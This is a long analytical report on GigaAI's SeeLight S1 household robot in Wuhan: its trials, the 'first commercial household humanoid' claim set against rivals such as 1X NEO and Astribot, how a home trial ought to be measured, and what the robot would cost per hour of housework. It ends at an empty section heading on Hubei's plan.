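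A delivery by another company raises a small doubt about the figure. On 6 August, Chengxin Zhilian (诚芯智联), also based in Optics Valley, began handing over nearly 100 inspection robots at the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre, starting with 30 four-legged machines. 第一财经's *华中地区最大规模机器人在光谷集中交付* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Xia Ke calling this the largest single delivery so far in central China's robot industry. That claim would conflict with GigaAI having delivered 100 robots at once in the same city two months earlier. However, GigaAI may have introduced its robots gradually, or Xia may not have counted robots that their maker kept.

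### Who ordered the 100 robots?

In its report on GigaAI's June funding round, 智东西 said the S1 had won China's first order for 100 robots in real household settings and would begin large-scale operation in the third quarter, but it did not name the buyer. 证券时报's *极佳视界再获10亿元B2轮融资 加速生产力场景规模化落地* covers the same round and shares much of the wording, but does not mention the order.

The order is probably for the Optics Valley Apartments, since the number of robots, the household setting and the starting date all match. If so, the buyer could be the owner of the complex, a public body or the Innovation Centre, which had already received GigaAI's first Maker H01. At the hardware cost tech360.tv implies, 100 robots would be worth nearly $3 million.

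Until GigaAI names the buyer, the order is poor evidence that anyone wants the S1 for housework. A landlord that spends its own money must expect the robots to be useful to tenants, but a partner in the project might buy them just to support the test or collect data. The "order" may also be a promise to buy later, in which case nobody had paid anything by June.

The family trial involves another 100 places. It is unclear whether GigaAI would build 100 more robots for it, bringing the number in use to about 200, or move the existing 100 out of the apartments.

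### Why did the date of the family trial change?

According to tech360.tv, Zhu Zheng, who heads the SeeLight brand, said in May that Wuhan families would get the robot for free testing as early as the first half of 2027. By 7 June he had told Shen and Du that trials would open to real households in the third quarter of 2026. Chen and Liu in China Daily and 武 at China News Service gave the same quarter. The change moved the start of home trials up by three months to a year.

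GigaAI has not explained the change. It may have brought the trial forward in response to public interest, as Chen and Liu reported more than 2,000 messages from people eager to sign up. Or the two dates may refer to different steps. 武 wrote that the team planned to offer 100 free places in the third quarter and open them to applications, so the robots might have arrived later. But Chen and Liu say explicitly that the project would begin in the third quarter.

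The third-quarter date given in June is the better guide to what GigaAI intended that summer. It is more recent, and three news organisations reported it, one of them after interviewing Zhu. The May date, the first half of 2027, reached English readers third-hand. It may still prove more accurate, because the third quarter ended without any report of a robot in a family's home, and that later period is still ahead.

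There were more than 2,000 messages for 100 places, or more than 20 for each, although a WeChat message is not a formal application. One came from a working woman who looks after two children and elderly parents. A couple, both 75, hoped the robot would cook, clean, remind them to take their medicine and chat with them. Another person, who had two dogs and two cats, wondered whether a robot could help.

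GigaAI said it would give priority to homes with elderly people, children or pets. Zhu told Chen and Liu that the selection should also cover different kinds of family, and that participants would get guidance and a way to report problems. Some families might be chosen for needs that the S1 could not yet meet. Shang Dengke, the project manager, told 武 that the robot was going to learn to read picture books, keep people company and clean up after pets.

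Families will probably have to wait longer. humanoid.guide says that GigaAI expected the S1 to be in shops in June 2027. This may be a misunderstanding, because tech360.tv gives the same month as the target for cutting the hardware price and mentions no sale date. Shang thought that household robots could become as common as cars in three to five years (2029 to 2031). Huang Quanzhou, who runs operations at the Innovation Centre, expected them to become more common in expensive housing developments and care homes within one to three years, and to enter more ordinary homes over the next five years and beyond. Both men work on the project or with its maker, so their estimates are probably optimistic.

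### What happened to the SeeLight S2?

Shen and Du reported that GigaAI would launch the S2 in the third quarter of 2026, with a smaller base, longer battery life and longer reach. Zhu said the new model would work better in compact kitchens and bathrooms.

The planned 60% cut in the base's volume would reduce its width and depth by about 37% each, if its height stayed the same and both shrank in the same proportion. A base 60 centimetres wide, for example, would become 38 centimetres wide, which could let the robot pass a chair that would otherwise block it.

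GigaAI also planned to take advance orders for a "founder edition" for real homes in the same quarter, according to 智东西. The outlet expects the breakthrough in household robots to come from the S2 and a later S3 rather than the S1, which suggests the S1 is more a test model than a finished product.

GigaAI did release a two-legged robot that summer. 香港商報's *極佳視界發布通用雙足人形機器人Maker L01 曾獲華為哈勃投資* (2026) reported the release of this robot, the Maker L01, on 21 August. In September, GigaAI's agreement with the computer maker D-Robotics still listed the S1 as a robot for testing its software. GigaAI has not said why the S2 was delayed. The reason may have been the difficulty of giving a robot both a longer reach and a smaller base, or the much larger orders from factory customers.

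The delay may also have affected the family trial. Families were to receive the S1, according to both tech360.tv and 房 and colleagues, even though the S2 was due in the same quarter as the trial. Much of what GigaAI learned from an S1 trial about reach and narrow corridors would apply less well to the next model. GigaAI may therefore have decided to wait for the S2, though this is only a guess.

### Why put a household robot in a shopping centre?

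The partnership with Red Star Macalline (红星美凯龙), a Chinese chain of furniture malls, would let the public see GigaAI's robots before many homes have one. According to the August text from 中华网, Zhu and Sun Shaoyan, GigaAI's vice-president for products, visited the chain's headquarters and reached an understanding with its executive president, Zhu Jiagui. The two companies plan to try out robots that greet customers, give guided tours and patrol the malls, and to explore trial showrooms across the chain's national network.

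The text describes furniture malls as an intermediate step before the robot enters homes, because their rooms are furnished to look like homes. It gives no opening date, number of robots or value for the deal.

Greeting and guiding would teach the robot little about housework, because they depend on speech and on driving safely through a crowd, and hardly use the grippers. The showrooms could be more useful. A mall might have dozens of differently furnished kitchens and bedrooms where GigaAI could test whether the robot can map an unfamiliar room and find its way to the counter. GigaAI says that malls offer varied data and also have advantages for data security, the latter presumably because nobody lives in a showroom. But showrooms also have no cooking or dirty laundry, so success in a display kitchen would be weak evidence that the robot can work in a family's kitchen.

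The commercial benefit to GigaAI is clearer. People furnishing a flat are likely customers for a household robot, and they could check whether it fits through a doorway before buying one.

### What should a home trial record?

A trial in 100 homes could answer most of the open questions about the S1, but only if GigaAI records more than whether families liked the robot. It should first count how often a person has to help. Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen's home-cleaning robot service grabs overseas attention* (2026) reports that when X Square's robots go out with human cleaners in Shenzhen, the cleaner does the complex work while the robot wipes tables, picks up debris and ties rubbish bags. A clean flat after such a visit is therefore very little evidence of what the robot can do.

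Help should include a remote operator taking control, an engineer restarting the software and a resident moving a chair out of the way. The intervention rate should be the number of times the robot needs help divided by the hours it spends working. If it works for two hours a day and needs help six times, the rate is three interventions an hour. Dividing by the sixteen hours the family is awake would give a rate below 0.4 for the same performance.

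The share of chores finished without help also needs careful measurement. Suppose a family makes 100 requests. The robot declines 20 because it doesn't know how to do them, attempts 80 and finishes 60, but needs help with 15 of those 60. It has completed 45% of the requests by itself. GigaAI could still report a 75% success rate by leaving out the declined requests and including the chores finished with help. The requests should also be the family's own, since a list chosen by the company would favour chores the robot has practised.

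GigaAI should publish results for each home as well as the average. An average of 70% might mean that the robot succeeds about 70% of the time in every home, or that it succeeds 95% of the time in half the homes and 45% in the rest. The second pattern would suggest that features of the home, such as a narrow kitchen or dark worktops, affect the success rate. GigaAI would also need to say how long its staff trained the robot in each home before the trial, because a month of preparation would make the results much less relevant to an ordinary buyer.

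Breakages are rarer than failed chores, so measuring how often they happen takes far more data. If a robot does 300 chores without breaking anything, its true breakage rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, because a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit at three divided by the number of attempts. At that rate, a robot doing three chores a day might break something about once a month. But 100 homes at the same pace would produce 9,000 chores in 30 days. If nothing broke, the limit would fall to one breakage in 3,000 chores, or about one every three years for each family. This is the best argument for a trial with 100 robots instead of five. The trial should count chipped cups separately from flooded kitchens and injuries, and it should also record near misses.

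Finally, a trial has to last long enough for the novelty to wear off. In the first week, a family may ask the robot to fold a shirt just to watch it. By the eighth week, they will probably ask only if it saves them trouble, so weekly requests are a good measure of whether the robot is useful. The results also have to include families who stop using it. Suppose the robot succeeds 80% of the time in 60 homes and 40% of the time in the other 40, with equal use in each home. The average success rate is 64%. If the 40 families with the lower rate stop using the robot, the average among the remaining users rises to 80%, even though the robot has not improved.

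GigaAI plans to collect data from the homes, with the families' consent, to check the robot's functions and find faults, so it should have much of what these measures require. It has not said it will publish any of this data. When 武 asked people in Wuhan about household robots, they mostly wanted to know whether one would be practical and worth the money, and hoped it would be more than a passing novelty.

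## Is it the first commercial household humanoid robot?

The SeeLight S1 is not the first commercial household humanoid robot. It was not on sale when GigaAI unveiled it in May 2026, and there have been no reports since of a household buying one. GigaAI claimed only that the S1 is China's first general-purpose household humanoid. Even that is doubtful, because another Chinese company, Astribot, showed a similar robot doing housework in 2024.

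### How the claim changed in the retelling

eWeek attributed the words "China's first general-purpose household humanoid robot" to GigaAI itself. tech360.tv repeated the claim as a fact. ProPakistani left out "humanoid" and called the S1 China's first general-purpose household robot. This sounds more modest but is harder to defend, because the S1 then has to come before general-purpose household robots of every shape.

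China News Service also left "humanoid" out of its claim. On 7 June, 武 called the S1 "中国首个面向家庭场景的通用机器人", China's first general-purpose robot for home settings. Shen and Du covered the same visit that evening for Global Times under a headline that begins "China's first general-purpose humanoid robot". The headline adds "humanoid" and mentions the home as the place of the trial instead of as part of the robot's description.

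Taken literally, that headline is false. Unitree, a Hangzhou company, makes general-purpose humanoids and shipped more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025, according to 澎湃新闻's *具身智能进入“从1到100”的爆发期* (2026). Shen and Du's article itself is more careful, describing the S1 as the first such robot to enter "real household scenarios on a trial basis". But the headline spread further, and the next morning Diario del Pueblo's *El primer robot humanoide de uso general de China* (2026) repeated it in Spanish almost word for word.

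Translation probably also stretched the claim. The Chinese word 场景 means a setting or scenario, so a furnished show flat can be a "household setting" even if nobody lives there. In English, a "real-home trial" suggests a family. eWeek reported in June that Chinese media were calling the project the country's first large-scale real-home trial of a general-purpose household robot, although the robots were apparently working in model flats.

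The word "commercial" seems to have a separate origin. humanoid.guide, retelling Fast Company, wrote that GigaAI's plan would put "a commercial humanoid robot into domestic settings", but did not call it the first. tech360.tv, in a passage about the market researcher LeadLeo, said that no humanoid for household errands was commercially available. Combining these statements with GigaAI's "first" produces "the first commercial household humanoid", a claim none of the three sources makes.

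The broadest version of the claim appeared in August, when GigaAI's promotional text on 中华网 called SeeLight the first consumer robot brand to operate at scale in household settings. That wording isn't limited to China, humanoids or general-purpose robots, so it also covers robot vacuum cleaners, which have been in ordinary homes for years. GigaAI presumably meant robots that can do many kinds of housework, but even in that sense, "at scale" meant about 100 robots being tested.

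### Does the S1 meet the description?

A "commercial household humanoid" has to be humanoid, designed for the home, and commercial. If "general-purpose" is added, it also has to be able to do many kinds of work. A robot is commercial if people can order it and a buyer has paid for one and received it.

The S1 is a humanoid in the loose sense common in Chinese industry, which allows wheels and grippers. But Unitree's figure of 5,500 excludes wheeled robots with two arms, and heise online's *Chinese robot Astribot S1 performs household tasks* calls Astribot's wheeled machine "semi-humanoid". A stricter definition would not help GigaAI much, because it would exclude its own robot as well as the closest Chinese rival.

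"Household" is also a fair description of the S1, even if the robot turns out to share parts with GigaAI's factory robot, the Maker H01.

"General-purpose" is harder to judge because it has two senses. In the weak sense, one machine does several unrelated chores, and the S1 qualified with its seven subtasks in June. In the strong sense, it should also manage chores that nobody has specifically taught it. Zhu Zheng told Shen and Du that the S1 does not follow pre-written scripts and can plan the steps of a request by itself, but it must also be able to carry out those steps. When GigaAI tested a later model on the similar-looking H01, the model averaged only 13.3% on unfamiliar tasks. The S1 was designed to be general-purpose, but GigaAI had not shown that it was so in the strong sense.

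The S1 was not a commercial product in May 2026. It had no retail price, families could not order it, and the planned trials were free. The order for 100 robots reported in June almost certainly did not come from households.

### How do its rivals compare?

Astribot is the biggest problem for GigaAI's own version of the claim. Astribot released footage of its S1 in April 2024 and officially launched it a few months later, according to New Atlas' *Humanoid homebot tackles impressive array of household chores*. The launch video shows the robot vacuuming, making waffles, serving tea and feeding a cat. Like GigaAI's S1, it has two arms, grippers and a wheeled base. Astribot said it filmed everything at normal speed and that the robot worked without remote control, except when a person wearing virtual-reality goggles used it to play with the cat.

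This was a company video, with the same weaknesses as GigaAI's. In one scene a cable runs to the robot's base, so it may not have been working on battery power. Astribot also gave no price or release date. But GigaAI claimed its robot was the first of its kind, and Astribot had shown one of the same kind about two years earlier. The chores shown at that launch were mostly domestic, though humanoid.guide's *Welcome, Astribot S1!* now describes the robot as a machine for homes, workplaces and industrial tasks, so GigaAI could argue that it is not specifically for the home.

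UBTECH, a robot maker in Shenzhen, has a much stronger commercial record than GigaAI, but its U1 robot has a different purpose. The company opened pre-orders for the U1 on the shopping site JD.com on 2 June 2026. Gasgoo's *XiaoZhi Weekly News* (2026) reported more than 2,110 pre-orders by mid-June. According to TechNode, UBTECH's founder, Zhou Jian, said at the launch on 30 June that orders across all sales channels had passed 11,000. The second figure is nearly 9,000 higher after about two weeks, so it may include channels that the first left out. Neither report includes how much customers had paid.

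UBTECH's U1 is a lifelike companion. 澎湃新闻 lists its uses as daily company, emotional support, "life aesthetics" and help with socialising, and does not mention housework. UBTECH calls the U1 the world's first full-size, mass-produced, ultra-bionic humanoid. The company planned to ship the first orders on 16 September, but by early December there was no confirmation that any had arrived.

Qiyuan (启元机器人), the consumer robot business of the materials company Swancor, took public pre-orders for two small robots from 23 August. The Q1 is 88 centimetres tall, weighs about 15 kilograms and folds up to fit in a backpack. The T1 is about a metre tall and switches between a wheeled humanoid form for indoors and a four-legged one for rough ground. *启元机器人开卖，人形机器人迎来进家庭时刻* (向, 2026) explains that the company chose not to build a full-size machine to do all the housework. The Q1 is meant for companionship,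 play and learning to program. The same article credits Qiyuan with the world's first personal robot whose character owners can design and the world's first that can change shape, but each claim covers only a narrow category of robot.

Swancor reported 210 million yuan (about 31 million dollars) in advance payments for its robots in the first half of 2026. This was before the public pre-orders in August and the smaller ones at trade shows in July, so much of the money may have come from distributors or other businesses. In mid-September, China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) still described delivery as coming soon. Nine days later, 邓 (2026) wrote in *启仔远仔，想成为第一个被你带回家的硅基伙伴* that the robots were in stock and available to buy.

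OneRobotics, the Shenzhen company behind the smart-home brand SwitchBot, has a household robot called the OneRo H1. In May 2026 it announced a 45-million-yuan deal to supply a customer with data. According to tech360.tv, the H1 would record tasks such as tidying and fetching in kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and balconies. The deal gives OneRobotics a commercial use for the H1 without putting it on sale to families. Homecrux saw SwitchBot's humanoid at the CES trade show in January 2026, alongside others from LG and Swancor, and thought that every humanoid there looked far from ready for real homes.

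X Square Robot was the furthest ahead in getting robots into paying customers' homes, where they were already working by June 2026. But those customers were paying for a visit from a human cleaner, so the company was selling a cleaning service that included a robot, not the work of a robot alone.

The table shows how far each had got commercially by early December 2026.

| Robot or service | Unveiled | Orders or payments | Price | First delivery to a household |
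|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeLight S1 | May 2026 | 100 reported, buyer unnamed | None | None reported |
| Astribot S1 | April 2024 | None published | None at launch | None reported |
| 1X NEO | October 2025, with pre-orders | First year's output reportedly sold out | $20,000, or $499 a month | Promised by the end of 2026 |
| UBTECH U1 | June 2026 | Over 11,000 orders | 119,800 to 990,000 yuan | Due from September, not confirmed |
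| Qiyuan Q1 and T1 | By July 2026 | 210 million yuan in advance | 1,000-yuan deposit, then the balance | Due in September, not confirmed |
| OneRobotics H1 | January 2026 | 45-million-yuan data deal | None for consumers | None reported |
| X Square's cleaning service | By June 2026 | Paid visits | 149 yuan for three hours | Visits under way by June 2026 |

The other three tests change the picture, because the robots with the most orders in China are not designed for housework.

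| Robot or service | Humanoid form | Designed for the home | Does several chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeLight S1 | Yes, on wheels | Yes | Yes, after training |
| Astribot S1 | Yes, on wheels | Partly | Yes, in company videos |
| 1X NEO | Yes, on legs | Yes | Yes, often with a remote operator |
| UBTECH U1 | Yes | Yes | No, a companion |
| Qiyuan Q1 and T1 | Yes, but small | Yes | No, mainly companions |
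| OneRobotics H1 | Yes | Yes | In development |
| X Square's cleaning service | Robot with arms | Yes | Yes, beside a cleaner |

### How much of NEO's work do people do?

The S1's strongest rival for the title of first commercial household humanoid is NEO, a two-legged robot from 1X, a company founded in Norway and now based in California. 1X opened pre-orders in October 2025, seven months before GigaAI unveiled the S1. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reports that the company calls NEO the "world's first consumer-ready humanoid robot". 1X charges $20,000 for early access, which includes priority delivery in 2026, or $499 a month for a subscription with later delivery.

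Demand seems to have been strong. eWeek's *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year* says the first year's production capacity reportedly sold out within five days. 1X has since begun full-scale production in Hayward, California. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* puts capacity there at 10,000 robots in the first year and more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027.

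In May 2026, 1X planned to deliver the first NEO robots to private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming". He described a video in which a bodiless NEO head, rejected as a factory defect, found a film on a television when someone asked. Some employees were already using such heads to control their homes, though the heads did no housework.

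NEO has relied heavily on teleoperation for housework. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal spent a day with the robot around the time pre-orders opened. It put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded her sweater and fetched water from the fridge. A company employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled it during all of these tasks, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026). When the hosts of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork tried it, it could not pick up an object from the floor and struggled to keep its balance, and a person had to finish the tasks for it.

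1X says openly that NEO works by itself by default and that owners can ask for human help with chores it does not know. Out of the box, it is supposed to open doors, fetch objects, switch on lights, hold a conversation and find its way around. For harder chores, the owner can use Expert Mode, choosing a task and a time in an app. An operator then takes control of the robot at that time and does the chore, and the recording becomes training data. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, has said that operators will do a considerable part of the work at first. He argues that the company cannot improve the product without customers' data.

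There is a good case for this approach. Homes vary far more than simulators do, and a robot that works with human help can start collecting useful recordings at once. The owner of a NEO also gets the chores done either way. But if operators do most of the work, 1X is mainly selling remote domestic labour rather than a robot. Suppose every NEO does two hours of chores a day. If operators control all of that work, one person on an eight-hour shift can serve four homes, so 10,000 robots need 2,500 operators on duty each day. If the robots do 90% of the work alone, one person can serve 40 homes, and 250 operators are enough.

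This is why "autonomous" is more useful for describing a particular chore than a whole robot. NEO might fetch a bottle of water by itself but need a person to control it while it folds a shirt. A video of it folding the shirt would then show what its hands can do but provide no evidence about its AI.

1X has tried to reduce the need for operators. In January 2026, after Stern's test, 1X (2026) announced a world model that it said would let NEO attempt any request, even with unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar places. Progress since then is hard to judge. In July the company showed NEO's new hands screwing in a light bulb, assembling Lego and picking grapes. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) reports, citing the American magazine Wired, that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, was impressed by the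 same hands but thought the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

The S1 may be more autonomous than NEO. Accounts of the S1's June demonstration mention no operator, but GigaAI has not published how often people step in. 1X has at least told customers to expect an operator.

### Which version of the claim is left?

The best argument for GigaAI is that a video should not be enough to make a robot "first". By that standard, Astribot's launch counts for little, because it came with no price and no date. NEO is not Chinese, and the U1 and the Q1 do not do housework. GigaAI had a robot designed for chores and a date for putting 100 of them into housing, and testing there began within two weeks of the launch. The company had also shown that it could ship hardware. Gasgoo had reported the first delivery of its Maker H01 as the start of orders from several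 customers. Homecrux, which had been unimpressed by the humanoids at CES, called the S1's launch a surprise.

This is a reasonable argument for giving GigaAI credit, but the company claimed that the S1 was the first robot of its kind in China, not the first to reach a certain stage of testing. If getting out of the laboratory is what counts, X Square has a strong case too, because its robots were visiting homes where people lived at about the time GigaAI's were working in what seem to have been empty flats. In June, People's Daily Online described GigaAI's free family trials as a milestone for robots in real households, but six months later there were still no reports that the trials were under way.

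The best-supported claim is that GigaAI began China's first large trial of general-purpose housework robots in residential flats. eWeek attributed a similar claim to Chinese media, but that version suggested families were living with the robots. Even the claim made here is only probably true, because it depends on whether GigaAI really installed about 100 robots and whether X Square already had a fleet of similar size at work.

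No robot is yet clearly the first commercial household humanoid, if that means a full-size robot that does chores and that a family has bought and received. UBTECH may have delivered a humanoid to a home in September, but as a companion rather than to do chores. 1X is the closest, and plans to deliver the first NEO by the end of 2026.

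## What would it cost a household?

GigaAI has not set a price for the SeeLight S1. In May 2026 Zhu Zheng, who heads the SeeLight brand, said the developers wanted to get the hardware cost below 100,000 yuan, about $14,700, by June 2027. According to tech360.tv, that would halve the cost, so the hardware for each S1 probably cost around 200,000 yuan at launch.

If a family could buy the robot for 100,000 yuan and it worked as fast as a person for two hours a day, the housework would cost about 41 yuan an hour over four years, compared with about 50 for a cleaner in Shenzhen. If the robot took three times as long as a person, work that a person could do in an hour would cost about 123 yuan. GigaAI will probably also need to charge more than the hardware costs.

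### Hardware cost and retail price

Some coverage turned the target into a retail price. In its report of a June 2027 retail launch, humanoid.guide gave a price of about $15,000. The amount and month match Zhu's hardware target, so this is almost certainly the same figure with a product launch added. GigaAI's August text on 中华网 still gave no price.

A retail price normally has to cover delivery, warranty repairs, customer support, software development and the seller's profit as well as the hardware. If hardware made up 70% of the price, for example, a robot with 100,000 yuan of hardware would sell for about 143,000 yuan.

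GigaAI could also sell the robot at a loss, because robots in homes would bring it data and perhaps, later, subscription income. Losing 50,000 yuan on each of 10,000 robots would cost 500 million yuan, a seventh of what the company raised between March and June 2026. It could afford that loss once, but could hardly afford to lose as much per robot on the number it eventually hopes to sell.

### Where the money goes

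GigaAI has not published a breakdown of the S1's cost. In a wheeled robot with two arms, much of the cost usually comes from the joint modules, which each contain a motor, a gearbox, a position sensor and control electronics. The gearbox has to be precise because the arm magnifies any looseness. If a shoulder joint is off by a tenth of a degree, a gripper 70 centimetres away misses by about 1.2 millimetres.

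The joints also have to be strong. Holding three kilograms of wet laundry 70 centimetres from the shoulder takes about 21 newton-metres of torque, not counting the arm's own weight. This is one reason the cheapest humanoids are a poor guide to the S1's cost. 第一财经's *最高近百万元的“赛博伴侣”，谁会买单？* (2026) reports that some small, agile models sell for under 30,000 yuan, but a robot that dances well may still be too weak to lift a full laundry basket.

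Larger orders reduce the cost of some parts much more than others.

| Part | Likely effect of building more robots |
|---|---|
| Joint modules | Large, because suppliers can automate machining and testing |
| Grippers | Moderate, as a simple gripper has few motors to begin with |
| Frame and covers | Large, because many robots share the cost of the moulds |
| Cameras and distance sensors | Small, since phones, cars and robot vacuums already use them in huge numbers |
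| Onboard computer | Small, unless GigaAI buys enough to negotiate a discount |
| Battery | Small, because battery cells are already a mass-market product |
| Assembly and testing | Large, as workers get faster and machines take over some steps |

Shang Dengke, the S1's project manager, said his team was cutting costs through larger production runs and Chinese-made core parts. Larger runs spread the cost of moulds over more robots. If a set costs one million yuan, it adds 10,000 yuan to each robot in a run of 100, but only 100 yuan to each in a run of 10,000. Cheaper joints could also lower the cost. Two arms with seven joints each have 14 joint modules, so taking 1,000 yuan off each module saves 14,000 yuan per robot.

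The S1's simpler mechanics also help keep its cost down. UBTECH's technicians told 第一财经 that the head of the company's lifelike U1 companion robot has two or three thousand parts, equal to 60% to 70% of the material in its Walker S2 industrial robot. The S1 has no moving face, and its grippers and wheels avoid much of the cost of fingered hands and legs.

The learning curve, a rule of thumb, assumes that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. At 20% per doubling, halving the cost takes roughly 3.1 doublings, so GigaAI would have to go from 100 robots to about 860. At 15%, it would have to reach about 1,900. If the S1 shares its main parts with the Maker robots, the factory order for 1,000 Makers would help, but GigaAI is spreading that order over three years and the deadline is June 2027.

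Prices elsewhere in the industry make the target believable. According to Gasgoo's *人形机器人，价格真崩了？* (2026), a full-size humanoid typically cost hundreds of thousands of yuan in 2024, and sometimes more than a million. China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) linked the fall in prices since then to a surge in production. In August, TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026) reported that EngineAI, another Chinese maker, had already cut the cost of a humanoid that can do practical tasks to below GigaAI's target. But EngineAI was describing its own costs, and its robot may have weaker arms or a cheaper computer than housework requires.

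### Is it cheaper than a cleaner?

To compare a robot with a cleaner, the useful figure is the cost of getting an hour's worth of human housework done. It can be written as

*c* = *k*(*P* + *M*) / (*T*(1 − *f*))

Here *P* is the purchase price, *M* is the total cost of maintenance and *T* is the number of hours the robot works over its life. The robot takes *k* times as long as a person to do a task, and *f* is the share of the work that a person does instead.

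Suppose the robot costs 100,000 yuan, lasts four years, has no resale value, needs 5,000 yuan of maintenance a year and works two hours every day. The total cost is then 120,000 yuan for 2,920 hours of work. Electricity would add little. At a typical household rate, a robot drawing 300 watts would use less than 0.2 yuan of electricity an hour.

The estimate for a human cleaner has to use a price from Shenzhen instead of a Wuhan wage. X Square's three-hour visits in Shenzhen cost 149 yuan, or about 50 yuan an hour for the human cleaner. Shenzhen is an expensive city, so cleaners in Wuhan probably charge less, which would make the robot worse value by comparison.

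| How the robot performs | Human housework replaced in four years | Cost per hour replaced |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as a person, no help | 2,920 hours | 41 yuan |
| As fast, but a person does one task in five | 2,336 hours | 51 yuan |
| Three times as slow, no help | 973 hours | 123 yuan |
| Three times as slow, and a person does one task in five | 779 hours | 154 yuan |

The robot costs less than the Shenzhen cleaner only in the first row. Judging by the June demonstration, a fair guess is that the S1 would also take three times as long. The complaints about other home robots that Shen and Du relayed suggest it could be much slower than that.

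But if the family is out all day, a slow robot could spend six hours on two hours' worth of chores, and the cost would fall from 123 yuan back to 41. Even if the extra wear tripled the maintenance bill, the cost would be only about 55 yuan. This works for chores that can wait, such as folding laundry, but not for making breakfast.

The need for help is a harder problem because it can take away that advantage. A robot that gets stuck at ten in the morning may do nothing until someone comes home. But the table assumes that a person does every fifth task in full. If the robot only needs someone to pick up a dropped sock, and that takes a tenth as long as the chore, the cost in the first row rises by less than one yuan.

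Whether the robot pays for itself also depends on how much suitable housework a family has. If a cleaner charges 50 yuan an hour, the robot has to replace 2,400 hours of the cleaner's work to break even, or about eleven and a half hours a week. At 40 yuan an hour, which may be closer to what a Wuhan family pays, it would have to replace more than fourteen hours a week. A family with only half an hour a day of chores the S1 can do would pay 164 yuan per hour replaced, however quickly the robot worked.

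Few families that hire a cleaner buy that many hours. Three hours a week at the Shenzhen price comes to about 31,000 yuan over four years, a quarter of the robot's cost. The cleaner can also scrub a shower and notice that the bin is full. The robot's advantage is being there every day. For someone who cares for two children and elderly parents, getting the dishes done each evening could be worth more than one thorough clean a week.

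The purchase price and the robot's lifespan are also uncertain. At a retail price of 143,000 yuan, with maintenance still at 5% of the price each year, even the robot in the first row would cost 59 yuan an hour. If a better model made a 100,000-yuan robot obsolete after two years, the older robot would cost 75 yuan an hour. The hourly cost could also fall if the robot gets faster, since Ye Yun told Chen and Liu that the S1 keeps learning through daily use. A robot that took three times as long as a person to do the same work for two years and then caught up would average about 62 yuan an hour.

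Renting would move some of this risk to the manufacturer. Merritt reports that 1X's subscription for NEO has a six-month minimum. At $499 a month, a family would pay about $3,000 to find out whether the robot was useful.

Sharing a robot between homes, as X Square's cleaning service does, would spread its cost over more housework. Suppose a shared robot works eight hours a day for 300 days a year, and maintenance costs 15,000 yuan annually. Each hour then costs about 17 yuan. If the robot takes three times as long as a person, that comes to 50 yuan per hour of human work, the same as the cleaner. Moving the robot between homes would add to this, so at that speed even a busy shared robot would probably cost more than the cleaner.

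### When could ordinary families afford one?

According to Chen and Liu, GigaAI's survey found that the public considers 50,000 to 100,000 yuan an acceptable price. They do not report how many people answered, who they were, or what they were asked, and GigaAI does not appear to have published these details, which could change what the result means. People who follow a robot company on WeChat are likely to accept a higher price than a random sample of Wuhan residents. Respondents may also have imagined the robot in the promotional video, which cooks eggs and cleans the toilet, rather than one that can do seven subtasks.

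Even if the survey is accurate, the hardware target is too high. If hardware is again 70% of the retail price, GigaAI would have to cut hardware costs to between 35,000 and 70,000 yuan to sell at a profit within the survey's price range. That is a reduction of 65% to more than 80% from about 200,000 yuan.

UBTECH's founder, Zhou Jian, suggested a higher price, telling 第一财经 that 100,000 to 200,000 yuan would not be expensive for a future robot that could do housework, provide emotional support and look attractive. Zhou sells companion robots in roughly that range, so his view is better evidence of what manufacturers hope to charge than of what families will pay.

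Shang told 武 that a single humanoid still costs too much for an ordinary family. He estimated that such robots will be as common in homes as cars in three to five years, or between 2029 and 2031, which 武 called optimistic. Zhu expects major breakthroughs in both the models and the business by 2028. The two forecasts are consistent if the technology works first and prices then take a few years to fall. But a cheaper robot would not be enough on its own. In the calculation above, a slow robot that works two hours a day would have to cost less than 29,000 yuan to match the Shenzhen cleaner, even if it needed no help from the family.

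### Market forecasts

Market forecasts provide little evidence about household demand for the S1. According to tech360.tv, the research firm LeadLeo put the global household robot market at $41 billion in 2025 and expects it to grow by 20% a year until 2027. Most of that is robot vacuum cleaners. The China Electronics Society forecasts a Chinese humanoid market of 870 billion yuan by 2030, according to the website of Shanghai's Lin-gang Special Area. If all of that were spent on robots at 100,000 yuan each, it would buy 8.7 million, whereas Unitree, one of the biggest makers, shipped just over 5,500 humanoids in 2025.

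Morgan Stanley forecasts that the global humanoid market could reach $5 trillion by 2050, with more than a billion robots in use, including 302.3 million in China and 77.7 million in the United States. Chen and Liu repeat these figures without the bank's assumptions about prices, wages or reliability. On this forecast, China would have roughly one humanoid for every four people. If the $5 trillion is annual revenue, the market would bring in up to $5,000 a year for each robot in use.

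The growth would also have to last 26 years. Gasgoo puts total worldwide shipments at under 2,000 as of 2024, and going from 2,000 robots to a billion by 2050 would take growth of about 66% a year. The billion also includes humanoids in factories and other workplaces, where a robot can work two shifts a day and pay for itself much sooner than one that folds a family's laundry.

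## Why does Hubei back a household robot?

Hubei backs the SeeLight S1 mainly because it wants a humanoid robot industry. The province made humanoids a strategic priority two years before the S1's launch, and its leaders talk mostly about factories, parts and data. Huang Quanzhou of the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre also argues that an ageing society and busy working couples need help at home. That need is real, but nobody has shown the S1 doing the personal care that frail old people depend on.

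### The plan and its targets

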